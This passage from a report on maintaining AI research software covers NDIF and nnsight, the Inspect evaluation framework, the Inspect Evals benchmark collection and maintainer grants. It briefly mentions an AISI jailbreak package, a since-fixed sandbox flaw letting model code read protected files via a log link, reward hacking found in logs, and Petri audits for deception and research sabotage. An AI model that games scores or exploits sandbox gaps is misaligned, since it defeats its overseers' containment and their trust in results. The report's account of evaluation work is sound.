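Authorisation is more complicated because more than one party sets the rules. Some companies publish a model's weights only to people who accept their terms on Hugging Face. Users must fetch a description of the model, without the weights, from Hugging Face before they can send a request to NDIF, so people the company has not approved cannot use the model through NDIF. The NSF pays for the computing, and NDIF's *The Fabric* limits its use to researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator. People elsewhere can still use nnsight on their own hardware.

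An ordinary research cluster gives one person a whole machine for hours, whereas an NDIF request may run for a fraction of a second on a model that other people are using. Some experiments need several runs in succession, so nnsight lets users bundle them into a session that waits in the queue only once and can pass activations from one run to the next without sending them back to the user's computer. Users can also submit a job, get its number and return for the results later.

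Quotas matter because nnsight puts few limits on what a researcher can write. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that an experiment can include a complete training loop, which could occupy a shared model for a long time while other people wait.

Isolating users from one another may have become harder since the redesign. According to the April guide, `print` statements inside a remote block run on the server and come back as log messages. This suggests that NDIF now executes the researcher's own Python, where it previously ran a graph built from a known set of operations. The 2025 paper's argument that sharing is safe relied largely on that graph. If the servers now run users' code, the team must restrict that code to keep it from reading other people's data or disturbing the shared model, which is a harder security problem.

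The engineers also choose which models stay in memory, since each loaded model occupies its own processors even when nobody is using it. The *Get Started* page mentions several sizes of Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, and a status page lists what is available. By April 2026, users could also have models deployed on demand, including checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. This lets people study less popular models without keeping all of them loaded, but whoever requests one presumably has to wait while its weights load.

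A service also has to stay compatible with the library on each user's computer. For example, nnsight's function for listing the models running on NDIF used to fail when the server's reply left a model's revision (the version of its weights) blank. Version 0.5.14 fixed this, but only for people who installed it. The same release changed how nnsight stores the service's web address and removed an old setting, so anyone who had customised that setting had to edit their code. Researchers might not expect that from a patch release, even before version 1.0.

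That release also added a file of tests for remote execution, and the maintainers limited the automatic checks to two other test files to make them run faster. This is a common compromise, but someone has to remember to run the remote tests separately.

The speed of other companies' software puts further pressure on the team. Many organisations run language models with vLLM, a program built for serving many requests quickly. In December 2025 the nnsight team largely rewrote its support for vLLM, and the new version can split a model across several processors. To keep the combination stable, the team pinned one of the packages vLLM needs to a specific version. In 2026 the developers of vLLM Lens, which is also built around vLLM, still listed gaps in nnsight's vLLM support, including missing support for the latest models and for one way of dividing a model between machines. They had an interest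 in pointing out these gaps, but they also noted that the nnsight team was working on large speed improvements.

### The team and its machines

In March 2026, NDIF listed nine people, all at Northeastern. Three are software engineers: Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, the principal software engineer and first author of the ICLR paper, and the research software engineers Michael Ripa and Adam Belfki. Emma Bortz manages technical outreach. The other five are professors, including David Bau, the director and principal investigator. An outside board of eleven people, mostly academics, advises the project.

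The professors, their students and outsiders also contribute to the software. One contributor, Butanium on GitHub, fixed several bugs in the vLLM support for version 0.5.14. Even so, three engineers is a small team for a library that changes this quickly and a service that takes requests from across the country.

They do not run the physical machines, which belong to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. In *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, published when the NSF announced the award, NCSA named its new DeltaAI cluster as the host. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also named DeltaAI as NDIF's main computing infrastructure, with the web front end on a separate research cloud in New England. By April 2026, NDIF's website listed Delta, a related NCSA cluster, and two types of processor, the H200 and the older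 A40, but not how many processors there were.

The partnership spares Northeastern from buying and housing a supercomputer, but a failure in Illinois can interrupt the service even when the team's own code is fine. The server software is open source, so another institution with enough processors could run its own version of NDIF. According to NDIF, contributors who work on the server need Docker as well as Python, so they need to know more than someone making a small fix to the library.

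### Training and use

NDIF runs workshops where undergraduate and graduate students learn to use the service to change a model's internal calculations. Its free online notebook for newcomers covers the steps from getting a key to running a first remote experiment. Callum McDougall wrote an nnsight tutorial for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety engineering. People who don't write code can use Workbench, a web application that runs experiments on NDIF's models from a browser. NDIF has partnered with PIT-UN, a public interest technology network of 63 universities and colleges, to widen the community.

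These activities bring in users, and some users become contributors. According to NDIF's *Get Involved* page, the team had no vacancies and expected future openings to be for student assistants and students on work placements. The team also invited unpaid contributions to the code.

In April 2026 NDIF claimed use at more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations. Neither figure measures how many people run experiments on the service in a given month. A paper may cite nnsight as related work without using it, and someone who runs nnsight only on a laptop doesn't use NDIF. The team asks researchers to email when they publish work that used either one. This is a sensible way to get a better count, but it depends on people remembering.

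GitHub stars, which work roughly like bookmarks, give a rough idea of interest in nnsight over time. Ecosyste.ms recorded 388 stars in October 2024. The team's GitHub page showed 777 in January 2026, and Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* listed 951 in late May or later. The server's code had 45 stars. Few people need that code, since most researchers who use NDIF only install nnsight.

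## Maintaining evaluation software in and around government: Inspect

Inspect began inside the British government. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now develops it with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit co-founded by Inspect's creator, J.J. Allaire.

### From a sabbatical to a shared project

Allaire was already known for data-analysis software when he developed Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025), an annotated version of a talk Allaire gave to Husain's course. Ecosyste.ms dates the code repository to 14 November 2023 and the first installable version to 3 April 2024. The institute announced the open-source release that May, shortly before an international AI summit in Seoul.

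In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair lists Inspect as one of three "products", alongside the institute's own test results and an international scientific report. AISI was then called the AI Safety Institute and had just over 30 technical researchers. The chair says he doesn't know how common it is for governments to publish open-source software. He argues for doing so because AI safety needs coordination across borders and institutions, and shared code is one way to get it.

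In his 2024 case study, Allaire argues for openness mostly because it builds trust. Outsiders can read the code and check the methods, which may reassure officials who are sceptical of AI. The project uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code with almost no conditions.

The design also lets the institute publish the framework while keeping some of its work private, because solvers and scorers can sit in separate Python packages. Husain describes an internal AISI package of jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety training) written as Inspect solvers. A researcher can import one and place it before the step that calls the model.

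In the talk, Allaire said that Inspect had over 100 external contributors and promised that the team would work with anyone who put effort into a pull request until it could be merged. Although people might want to use Inspect's web browsing and code execution tools in ordinary products, he preferred not to steer the tools towards such uses because his users care about evaluation.

By 2026 the UK AI Security Institute counted more than 240 contributors to the main package. This may not be strictly comparable with the earlier figure, which covers only outsiders, and a contributor can be someone who corrected a single line. The pace of releases is a better indication of the workload. The team had published 128 versions by early September 2025, about one every four days since the first. It published 11 between 6 and 31 October 2026.

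### When model providers change their interfaces

An evaluation of an agent, a model that works through many steps by itself, needs the dataset, solver and scorer of the "bar.txt" example, plus tools for running commands or editing files in a sandbox. Inspect records the whole run in a log. All of these parts can break, and AISI's *Changelog* (2026) describes in detail how.

Inspect connects to more than 20 model providers, and any of them can change its interface. The October 2026 releases fixed several failures caused by such changes. Perplexity had moved its Sonar models to a different interface, so Inspect's requests failed. Inspect's connection to Anthropic crashed under version 2.0 of Anthropic's Python library, and newer versions of OpenAI's library broke streamed replies for some agents running in sandboxes.

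The maintainers also have to add support for new models, and in the same month they did so for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Terra. Evaluators sometimes test a model before its release, under a codename that Inspect doesn't recognise, which can cause problems. Unrecognised Claude models, for example, failed with an error whenever an agent's set of tools changed partway through a run. Inspect now treats any Meta Muse model with an unfamiliar name as having the same capacity as Meta's current best model.

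Other faults could have produced wrong results without any error:

- When Inspect handled requests for two Hugging Face models at the same time, it could generate both sets of answers with the first model.
- Two built-in scorers gave a perfect score if the target answer became empty once the scorer had tidied it up.
- A blank option in a multiple-choice question could shift the letters of the other answers.

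Fixing a bug in Inspect can change evaluation scores. Some of its solvers used to put a prompt's text after its images, even if the evaluation's developer had chosen a different order. Version 0.3.278 keeps the original order, and the maintainers warn that baseline scores may shift when people rerun those evaluations. A researcher comparing a new model's score with last month's therefore has to know which version of Inspect produced each one.

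Evaluators also want to test coding agents built by other companies, such as Claude Code, without rewriting them for Inspect. A component called the agent bridge makes this possible. In the version Allaire presented in 2025, the bridge altered OpenAI's client library while the program was running. When the agent tried to call OpenAI, Inspect intercepted the call, sent it to the model under test and recorded the exchange.

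Inspect then has to imitate a provider closely enough for someone else's agent to work. In October the maintainers fixed one bug that passed a provider's error to the agent as a malformed success response and another that reported billing and timeout errors as generic server errors. An agent that gets the wrong error may retry when it should stop, or the reverse, so its score partly reflects the bridge's behavior.

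### Long runs, old logs and sandbox plugins

Agent evaluations can take many turns, and the conversation may become too long for the model to handle at once. Inspect can then shorten the conversation, which its developers call compaction. The October notes describe several faults in compaction. Inspect counted the reasoning of some OpenAI models twice, so it compacted their conversations too early. After a failed compaction, it could send the same request indefinitely. In another case, it dropped the original task from the recorded conversation, so a scorer could not see there what the model had been asked to do.

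Inspect saves checkpoints so that an interrupted run can resume, since a crash late in a long run wastes time and money. By the end of the month, a sample that failed with an error would restart from its latest checkpoint. The maintainers had also fixed a fault that stopped large checkpoints from resuming in the sandbox that uses Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The feature broke some existing datasets, however. Inspect began to read any column named `checkpoint` as a setting and to raise an error if its contents weren't valid, so people who used that name for something else had to tell Inspect to ignore the column.

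Inspect's log of a run holds the settings, each question with the model's output and score, the number of tokens used and any errors. Husain calls the log a cornerstone of the framework, since researchers use it to debug and reproduce results. Someone may want to rescore a log much later, so the maintainers can't simply drop an old format. Version 0.3.43 introduced a smaller, faster binary format and kept full support for the earlier JSON text format, according to a copy of the change log from Safety CLI.

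Both formats still needed fixes in October 2026. Some valid binary logs would not open, and some truncated ones looked empty instead of producing an error. In JSON logs, certain edits turned decimal numbers into text. When a user rescored or recovered a log, Inspect could also load code from a file named in that log, which is dangerous if the log came from a stranger. Version 0.3.286 stopped Inspect from doing this when recovering and recomputing logs.

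Other projects have to keep up with these formats. The R package vitals, for example, includes its own copy of Inspect's log viewer. Its tidyverse developers updated that copy in May 2026 and changed how the package identifies tasks to match Inspect.

Sandboxes raise the most serious security questions because the model's code runs inside them. Inspect uses Docker by default, and plugins let it use Kubernetes, Modal, Proxmox and other systems. For some time, Inspect read files from Docker containers using a Docker function with more privileges than the model had, so a model's code could replace a log file with a link to a protected file, and Inspect would read the protected file for the model.

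Version 0.3.286 closed this gap by reading files with the container's ordinary permissions. But the developers of every sandbox plugin then had to update its two functions for reading and writing files to accept a username. Until they did, the plugin would reject requests that named a user. With the Kubernetes plugin, some recordings of human testers' terminal sessions were lost as a result, although Inspect warned about it. The maintainers call the change "deliberate security tightening", and it's hard to see how they could have kept the old behaviour. Still, plugin developers had to do the work on a timetable they did not set.

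Four of the 11 releases in October had a section headed "Breaking Changes". Inspect's 0.3 version numbers permit such changes. On 6 October the maintainers moved the framework's basic data types into a new package, then removed the package eight days later. The old import paths had kept working throughout, so the removal affected only people who had already switched to the new package. For a long series of evaluations, it makes sense to use the same version of Inspect throughout.

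### The engineers inside AISI

AISI's *Software Engineer* advertisement is for the Core Technology team, which looks after Inspect along with much else. It lists what a new engineer might do:

- add a feature to one of Inspect's sandbox plugins
- help with a test of a frontier model, fixing faults that appear in Inspect because the laboratory has changed its software
- work with outside developers on Inspect or its plugins
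- make a new kind of open-weights model run on the institute's hosting platform
- design infrastructure for a particular research project.

The second of these is the work recorded in the October change log, and it can be urgent because a fault in the framework delays the analysis of results. In an advertisement for a similar post, which ResumeGeni reposted as *Full-stack Software Engineer (Research team)*, Apollo Research says it wants automated pipelines to minimise the time between getting access to an unreleased model and analysing the most important results.

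AISI hires for this team at every level from junior to staff engineer. It looks for production-quality code, Python, communication and teamwork, and treats experience with cloud systems, cybersecurity or machine-learning operations as a bonus. The criteria don't include research publications, though AISI values experience working alongside scientists. The job is in the civil service, so it requires a criminal record check and security clearance, which outside contributors to Inspect don't need.

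Inspect is one layer of a larger system. In 2026 the institute published an Engineering Playbook describing the rest, and the UK AI Security Institute divides it into five layers:

| Layer | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | The framework for writing and running tests, which is Inspect's job |
| Isolate | Containment for the model's code, matched to the risk of the work |
| Connect | A system between researchers and model providers that records calls and controls costs |
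| Run | The researcher's working platform: a machine, data, computing power and a way to deploy applications |
| Scale | Supercomputer-scale hosting for the largest open-weights models |

Each layer requires engineering work. Connect, for example, gives researchers a shared system for accessing model providers. If each researcher held separate accounts instead, nobody could easily see what the institute spends or check afterwards what a model received. But because every evaluation depends on the shared system, a careless change could stop them all. The Scale layer does for AISI roughly what NDIF does for academic interpretability researchers.

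The Playbook links to open-source code where it exists, but another organisation would have to build the other parts from their descriptions. Researchers can adopt one component at a time, while a government starting its own institute could use the five layers as a plan. AISI calls the release a snapshot and promises to keep it current, which adds documentation to its engineers' maintenance work.

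### What the adopters report

Apollo Research switched to Inspect after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on it. It cited "features which would take us months to build ourselves", in particular secure sandboxes for agents and tools for interpretability. According to its job advertisement, an engineer might also improve Inspect itself, for example by adding support for newer kinds of agent.

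METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems can carry out long tasks without help, has built an open-source platform on top of Inspect for running evaluations in the cloud. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of its technical staff, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. METR staff also contribute code to Inspect so that it can handle larger and more complex evaluations.

Both accounts appear in AISI's announcement of the Playbook, and an institute promoting its software will naturally choose satisfied users. Job adverts are a useful check, since organisations don't usually advertise for skills in software they have stopped using. METR has advertised for an infrastructure engineer whose main duties include running its Inspect deployment and the "cloud-native wrapper" around it. SecureBio's *Software Engineer, AI Safety and Biosecurity* post involves using Inspect to run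 a panel of biosecurity tests on frontier models, sometimes before the models are released.

The evidence that large AI companies use Inspect is weaker. Husain reports that many of them, including Anthropic, DeepMind and the company behind Grok, have adopted it as their framework of choice, but his account comes from a talk by Inspect's creator. AISI also mentions other government institutions without naming them. Neither source shows how much of a company's testing runs on Inspect, which may be used by only a few teams for some of their work.

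These adopters share the work of maintaining Inspect. METR and Apollo pay engineers who fix problems in Inspect that affect their own evaluations, and the fixes then reach all users. The adopters also create work for the core maintainers, who must review the changes and avoid breaking a platform they don't run.

### Meridian Labs

Anthropic gives the clearest public description of Meridian Labs, calling it "an AI evaluation nonprofit". The institute's Playbook announcement describes Allaire as "creator of Inspect and founder at Meridian Labs". Neither these announcements nor Meridian Labs' package pages give its funders, budget, staff numbers or country of registration. Meridian Labs is easy to confuse with Meridian, a shared workspace in Cambridge, England. The workspace received a £717,807 grant, unrelated to Inspect, from the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Meridian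 — Operating Costs*.

Most of Meridian Labs' software extends Inspect. Inspect Scout analyses the transcripts of AI agents, so that researchers can look for problems in thousands of logs they don't have time to read. Inspect SWE supplies ready-made software engineering agents, and its page, Meridian Labs' *inspect-swe 0.3.2* (2026), lists a release as recent as November 2026. Inspect Harbor runs tasks written for Harbor, a separate evaluation format, and Inspect Flow helps organisations run evaluations at scale.

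In 2026 Meridian also took over Petri, a tool Anthropic had released in October 2025 for finding worrying model behaviour such as deception or sycophancy. An auditor model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic had used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says it gave the project away so that Petri would be independent of any AI laboratory and people across the industry would see its results as neutral.

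Petri now runs on Inspect, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation describes it as a collaboration with AISI's Red Team, which does adversarial testing. AISI had already made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. AISI and Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, therefore work together on more than the core Inspect framework.

How the institute and Meridian Labs divide the work on Inspect is harder to establish. An older version of Inspect's documentation credits the institute alone, while the current version names both as joint developers. The suggested citation still names only the institute, and the code is still in a British government account on GitHub. The institute's own list, AISI's *Evals*, links to Meridian's pages for some evaluations, such as the Aider Polyglot coding test, and to Inspect Evals for others. The change log numbers each change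 but doesn't identify the contributor's employer, so it can't be used to calculate each organisation's share.

Individual engineers move freely between Inspect's repositories, which are largely one project from a contributor's point of view, even if the grants and salaries behind them are separate. Anthony Duong, an independent developer, worked on Inspect for seven months, five of them unpaid. He had 56 pull requests merged: 28 in the main framework, 25 in Inspect Evals and three in Meridian's Scout and SWE packages. They included support for Google's computer-use and command-line agents and a way to correct scores in existing logs. Meridian also based its Harbor package and its sandbox for Modal, a commercial cloud service, on his work.

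### When the creator works elsewhere

The arrangement has clear advantages for the institute. Allaire came on a sabbatical, and a nonprofit gives him a place to continue after it ends, while the institute keeps its own engineers and the repository. Meridian can also take on projects that would fit awkwardly inside one country's government. Anthropic wanted a neutral home for Petri, which it hoped its competitors would use, and a company would probably find a British ministry less suitable for that than an evaluation nonprofit.

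Government ownership has caused small disruptions. After the institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, the documentation eventually moved to a new web address. A policy change could matter much more, for example if ministers decided that publishing evaluation software no longer served the institute's security work. Because Meridian is involved, some of the people who know the code best wouldn't be subject to that decision.

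The neutrality that Anthropic sought depends partly on who pays Meridian. If most of its money came from one laboratory, users might reasonably ask whether that laboratory's needs came first. There is no sign of actual bias, but information about Meridian's funding is missing, which also makes it hard for an organisation that relies on Inspect, such as Apollo, to judge how long Meridian's half of the work will last.

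It is also unclear who has authority over Inspect's code. The Ecosyste.ms snapshot of the repository from late August 2025 shows a licence and a change log, but no governance file and no list of who must approve changes to which parts. Small projects often manage without these documents while everyone agrees. But if AISI wanted a feature for its own testing and Meridian thought it would harm other users, outsiders would have no written rule from which to predict the outcome.

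Control over releases is also separate from control over the code. JJ Allaire's profile on PyPI, the site from which most people install Python software, lists 15 packages, including the institute's main framework and its Kubernetes plugin as well as Meridian's Scout, SWE, Harbor, Flow and Petri. The profile shows only his publishing rights, so other people may have them too. Meridian publishes Scout through an automated process tied to its GitHub repository. This is safer than relying on one person's login because whoever controls the repository can make the next release.

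If the two organisations stopped working together, the MIT licence would let either of them, or METR or Apollo, continue developing the existing code. A copy would stay useful only while someone kept it working with the providers' latest interfaces, and one of the two organisations would have to do that without Allaire, who designed the framework.

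## Keeping a contributed collection correct: Inspect Evals

The developers of Inspect maintain one piece of software with one design, while Inspect Evals contains more than 120 evaluations by many different people. Most are benchmarks, published tests that researchers use to compare models. Each has its own dataset and scorer, many need their own sandbox, and most have a paper whose results the Inspect version ought to match. An engineer who knows Inspect thoroughly may still be unable to tell whether a model did badly on a chemistry test because it lacks knowledge of chemistry or because the scorer parsed its answers incorrectly.

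Contributors usually port a benchmark, which means rewriting it to run in Inspect, and small choices in a port can change the scores even when they aren't mistakes. One example is the port of CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the computational results of scientific papers. The original benchmark used an agent called AutoGPT, while the port uses Inspect's basic agent by default, which lowers accuracy, according to the Inspect Evals documentation. The port also ignores missing punctuation at the end of questions and answers. This tends to raise scores, because an agent with the right answer would otherwise get no credit if it left out a full stop when copying the question.

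scBench is a benchmark that tests how well models analyse data from single cells. An engineer who ported it reports in *scbench inspect evals* that differences in the harness, the software around the model, mattered more than the choice of model.

### Choosing the benchmarks

In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), Abbas, Waggoner and Olive describe eight months of running the collection at Arcadia Impact. They found candidate evaluations in technical reports, a newsletter on AI evaluation and user suggestions. In their roadmap, they gave each candidate a priority and a difficulty score and recorded which capabilities it covered, so that they could fill gaps in the collection.

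They preferred benchmarks that other researchers cite, that come from a major laboratory or academic group, and that are hard enough to distinguish between the best models. They favoured agent tasks over simple questions and answers. They also looked for published baseline results, which matter most for maintenance because a maintainer needs a score to compare the port with. Under Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, the maintainers may turn down a benchmark without such results unless it meets a strong strategic need.

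Some people in AI safety object to publishing benchmarks at all, since AI companies can train their models to do well on them. Jay Bailey, the project's head of technology and standards, thinks they have a point. In a reply to a contributor's 2026 post, he suggests asking whether you would be happy for a company to optimise for the benchmark. He thinks the answer might be no for advanced mathematics and yes for moral reasoning. This is his personal view and isn't part of the published criteria.

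### Five-week cohorts

New benchmarks came out faster than the maintainers could port them, so Arcadia periodically organised volunteers into cohorts. One technical project manager supervised five to ten engineers for five weeks.

The first week was for onboarding. Each contributor then wrote a Benchmark Development Plan, which set out the scope of the port, the scoring method and how to verify the results. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before any coding began, because a misunderstanding of the original paper is much easier to fix at that stage. Contributors then opened draft pull requests for further review, and finally submitted a finished pull request and a report on the evaluation's results. Pairs of contributors checked each other's ports on part of the data. If each volunteer took one benchmark, a manager with ten engineers had ten plans and ten ports to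 review in five weeks.

People could also contribute outside the cohorts. The maintainers opened GitHub issues for the benchmarks they most wanted, answered questions from anyone who took one on, and reviewed their code. AISI funded the collection's development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers.

Volunteers got code review from experienced engineers, practice with an evaluation framework that safety organisations use, and a public record of their work. Abbas and colleagues wanted the programme to teach skills as well as produce ports. They conclude that cohorts "effectively" scale contributions while maintaining quality, but they don't compare the volunteers' ports with anyone else's or report how many volunteers took part, finished, or kept contributing afterwards.

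Matt Fisher is the best-documented case of someone who stayed. According to Arcadia Impact, he joined its engineering taskforce as a volunteer in July 2024 and by January 2025 had become its main senior engineer, on contract. He already had about 20 years of software experience, so his case is a poor guide to what a beginner can expect.

A contributor named Declan describes working outside the cohorts in *fit testing ai benchmarking* (2026). He had built software frameworks for iPhone apps and was trying out a new career. The organisation CaML asked him to add its benchmark on moral reasoning under uncertainty to Inspect Evals, and he finished in three weeks, using Claude Code for the first time. He found the work closer to his old job than anything else he had tried, since it involved building tools to a specification and testing them well. He suspected that maintaining a framework would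 be more interesting than writing benchmarks for one.

### Checking a port against the paper

Automated tests check parts of a ported benchmark, such as its scorer and any custom tools, and confirm that an online dataset is still available. Someone also has to run the whole benchmark and read the logs to see whether the tasks can be completed, because a broken tool can make a capable model look weak. The logs can also show reward hacking, in which a model earns credit through a shortcut without doing the task.

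The maintainers then run a leading model on part of the benchmark and compare its score with the published one. They accept a difference of up to 5 percent and investigate anything larger. Larger gaps are fairly common because authors often leave out details such as the exact model version or the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. When someone changes the port, the maintainers must repeat the manual tests.

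Contributors run the full dataset when they can afford it. Otherwise they use a random sample, spending at most $100 or covering 10 to 20 percent of the data. Abbas and colleagues estimated the cost of a full run at April 2025 prices:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | $81.27 | $1.09 | $0.57 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | $197.14 | $1.57 | $2.26 |
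| GAIA Level 3 (the hardest tasks for a general assistant) | $1,265.02 | $9.37 | $15.11 |

At those prices, $100 would have paid for about 8 percent of a GAIA Level 3 run with GPT-4.5.

Small samples make the 5 percent rule less reliable than it sounds. Suppose that a paper reports a score of 70 percent, the port is perfect, and a contributor runs it once on 100 random questions. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance, is

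√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. If the rule means percentage points, a perfect port would miss the target more than a quarter of the time. Reducing that to one time in twenty would take about 320 questions. A faulty port that lowers the true score to 65 percent would pass about half the time. The rule is therefore useful as a reason to investigate, which is how the maintainers use it, but a pass is weak evidence that the port is right.

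Agent benchmarks often have too few tasks for even this comparison, and a model may fail all of them. In that case contributors must read the logs to check that the failures were not caused by something they could easily fix.

### How many runs are enough

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so contributors may run a benchmark several times and average the results. Abbas and colleagues set the number of runs with a rule from Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic. They choose 100 questions at random and run the model on each one 10 times. They then look for a number of runs, *K*, for which

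E[σᵢ²] / *K* ≪ Var(x̄).

Here σᵢ² is the variance of the model's scores on question *i* across repeated runs, and E[σᵢ²] is its average over all the questions. Var(x̄) is the variance of the questions' average scores, which is large when some questions are easy for the model and others are hard. The symbol ≪ means "much less than".

The rule works because repeated runs reduce only one of the two sources of error. With *N* questions, the standard error of the benchmark score is

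√((Var(x̄) + E[σᵢ²] / *K*) / *N*).

In an invented case, a model always gets 50 of 100 questions right, always gets 30 wrong and has an even chance on the other 20. The variance is 0.25 on each of those 20 questions and zero on the rest, so E[σᵢ²] is 0.05, while Var(x̄) is 0.19. One run gives a standard error of 4.9 points, five runs give 4.5, and an unlimited number would give 4.4. Running 500 different questions once each, for the same money as five runs of the 100, would cut the error to 2.2 points. More runs are therefore most useful when no more questions are available.

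The rule doesn't define "much less", so contributors have to decide how small is small enough. The trial also requires 1,000 answers, which take little compute to generate for multiple-choice questions but a lot for long agent tasks.

### Faults, fixes and changing scores

In September 2025, six staff from AISI and two from CAISI, its US government counterpart, sent the maintainers detailed feedback. Some users did not trust the ports and repeated the quality checks themselves. They had run into evaluations that crashed, badly configured tools, unnoticed reward hacking, and errors in the underlying datasets. Users also wanted to swap in a different scorer or sandbox without editing the source code, and to run hundreds of copies of an evaluation in parallel.

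Some problems are outside the maintainers' control. The MATH dataset of 12,500 competition problems went offline after a copyright complaint from The Art of Problem Solving, according to the UK AI Security Institute's list of the evaluations. The institute also lists the port of PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers, as a work in progress. Another port covers five of the 16 tasks in a test of models' knowledge about themselves.

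Fixing a benchmark can make its old scores misleading, so the maintainers give every task a version such as 3-A, as described in Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*. They raise the number when a change could affect results, for example a new prompt or a correction to the scorer. They change the letter when users have to call the task differently, for example because a setting was renamed.

MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks from 75 Kaggle competitions, had two new versions in a week. Version 3-A, released on 19 February 2026, removed a competition about right whales that was no longer available. Version 4-B, released on 26 February, raised the time limit to six minutes per sample and let users set processor and memory limits.

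Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-Bench, with illustrative scores, to show how such a change can mislead people. GPT-4o scores 0.909 (standard error 0.061) on version 3, and GPT-5 scores 0.955 (standard error 0.044) on version 4. GPT-5 appears to be better by 0.046, but it also had more time.

The formula that Abbas and colleagues use for comparing two models shows how little the gap means even without the change in time limit. Treating the scores as independent, they combine the standard errors:

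SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(0.044² + 0.061²) ≈ 0.075.

The 95 percent confidence interval, the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about −0.10 to 0.19. Since it includes zero, the scores don't show that GPT-5 is better. The scores match 20 and 21 successes out of 22 tasks, so the whole gap could come from one task.

Abbas and colleagues prefer a paired comparison when both models answered the same questions. They subtract one model's score from the other's on each question, then divide the standard deviation of these differences, SD_d, by √*N* to get the standard error. If GPT-5 solved the same 20 tasks as GPT-4o plus one more, SD_d would be 0.213 and the standard error 0.213 / √22 ≈ 0.045. The paired method removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others, so the interval narrows to between −0.04 and 0.13, which still includes zero.

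Researchers can handle the version change by rerunning the older model on version 4, or by installing the older package and running the new model on version 3. Both cost money, and the older package may have bugs that the maintainers have since fixed.

### Who does what

The code is in the British government's GitHub account. Allaire and Charles Teague of RAND, an American research institute, mentored the project, and Arcadia managed it day to day from January 2025. Its engineering manager set priorities, assigned work and reviewed code. Bailey, who had spent 20 months as a research engineer at AISI, became technical lead that autumn.

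After users complained about slow replies, the team set targets with its contributors' agreement. It would answer new pull requests within three days and follow-ups within 24 hours, and respond to bug reports within three days, usually with a fix. In a statement for Arcadia's funding appeal, Anthony Duong wrote that five of his six pull requests got a review within three working days. The reports also help AISI's own engineers, since complaints from the collection's users sometimes lead to changes in Inspect itself.

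In his 2026 reply, Bailey wrote that Arcadia ran the collection under contract to AISI. He called the structure "pretty confusing" and said that a restructuring had made future hiring uncertain.

### Why the collection stopped taking new code

By spring 2026, Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required anyone submitting a new evaluation to supply several reports as well as the code. One summarised the quality of the code. Another assessed whether the evaluation measured what its name implied and whether its data and scoring were sound. The contributor also had to analyse the transcripts for each model tested, or a random 100 of them if there were more. The maintainers offered instructions for Claude Code to help with this and advised against doing it all by hand. A human maintainer then reviewed the submission.

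On 8 May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting code for new evaluations. By then the collection had more than 120 evaluations, containing over 200 tasks. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that a single package of that size had become unsustainable because some evaluations needed conflicting versions of the same software and thorough checks on every submission took too long.

Authors now keep new evaluations in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to one exact version of the code. The evaluation then appears in the project's documentation, with instructions for running it. Kubernetes users had made a similar change when their shared collection of installation packages, called Helm charts, also outgrew a single repository.

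Automated checks confirm that the author's repository is public, that the specified version exists and that the name isn't already taken. Claude then reads the code to check that the tasks exist, look runnable and match their description, and that the code doesn't steal passwords or run a model's code without a proper sandbox. If Claude blocks a submission, the author can appeal and a maintainer can overrule it, according to the Inspect Evals user guide. The broader quality standards are now optional for evaluations submitted this way.

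The change solves the dependency problem, since an update to one evaluation can no longer break another. It also limits the risk, raised by Abbas and colleagues in 2025, that errors in a central collection could spread through the field. But correctness now depends much more on the authors. In its 2025 funding appeal, Arcadia justified the collection by pointing out that researchers would otherwise rely on unmaintained code in separate repositories, and that authors had too little incentive to test their work thoroughly. The register gives those repositories a common format and some basic checks, but it doesn't give authors a reason to keep fixing their code. Even when they do, people who follow the register's instructions get the old version until someone submits an update to the register.

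The maintainers still accept fixes to evaluations already in the collection. Contributors must add tests where the change calls for them and run the evaluation on a few samples. They may use AI agents to write the code, but they must review and test it themselves and answer human reviewers in their own words. The maintainers are also considering minimum standards for the register and a published quality score for each evaluation, which would restore some of the checking they gave up in May.

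## Grants to individual maintainers and small teams

Unlike Arcadia's engineers, who had a nonprofit to deal with the funders of Inspect Evals, Bryce Meyer applied for his own grants to support his work on TransformerLens. The money came from the Long-Term Future Fund and from donors on Manifund.

### How a stipend works

The Long-Term Future Fund was part of EA Funds, a grantmaker rooted in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its managers gave away donors' money, largely to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and engineered diseases. From 2017 until it closed in 2026, the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. The average grant was a little over $40,000, which can support one person for several months but would not run an organisation for long.

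Applicants sent in a proposal with a budget. A fund manager compared the budget with the market rate for similar work and sometimes changed it, and then the fund's chair and the director of EA Funds reviewed the amount. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on the sixteen months to that date, gives a median response time of 29 days.

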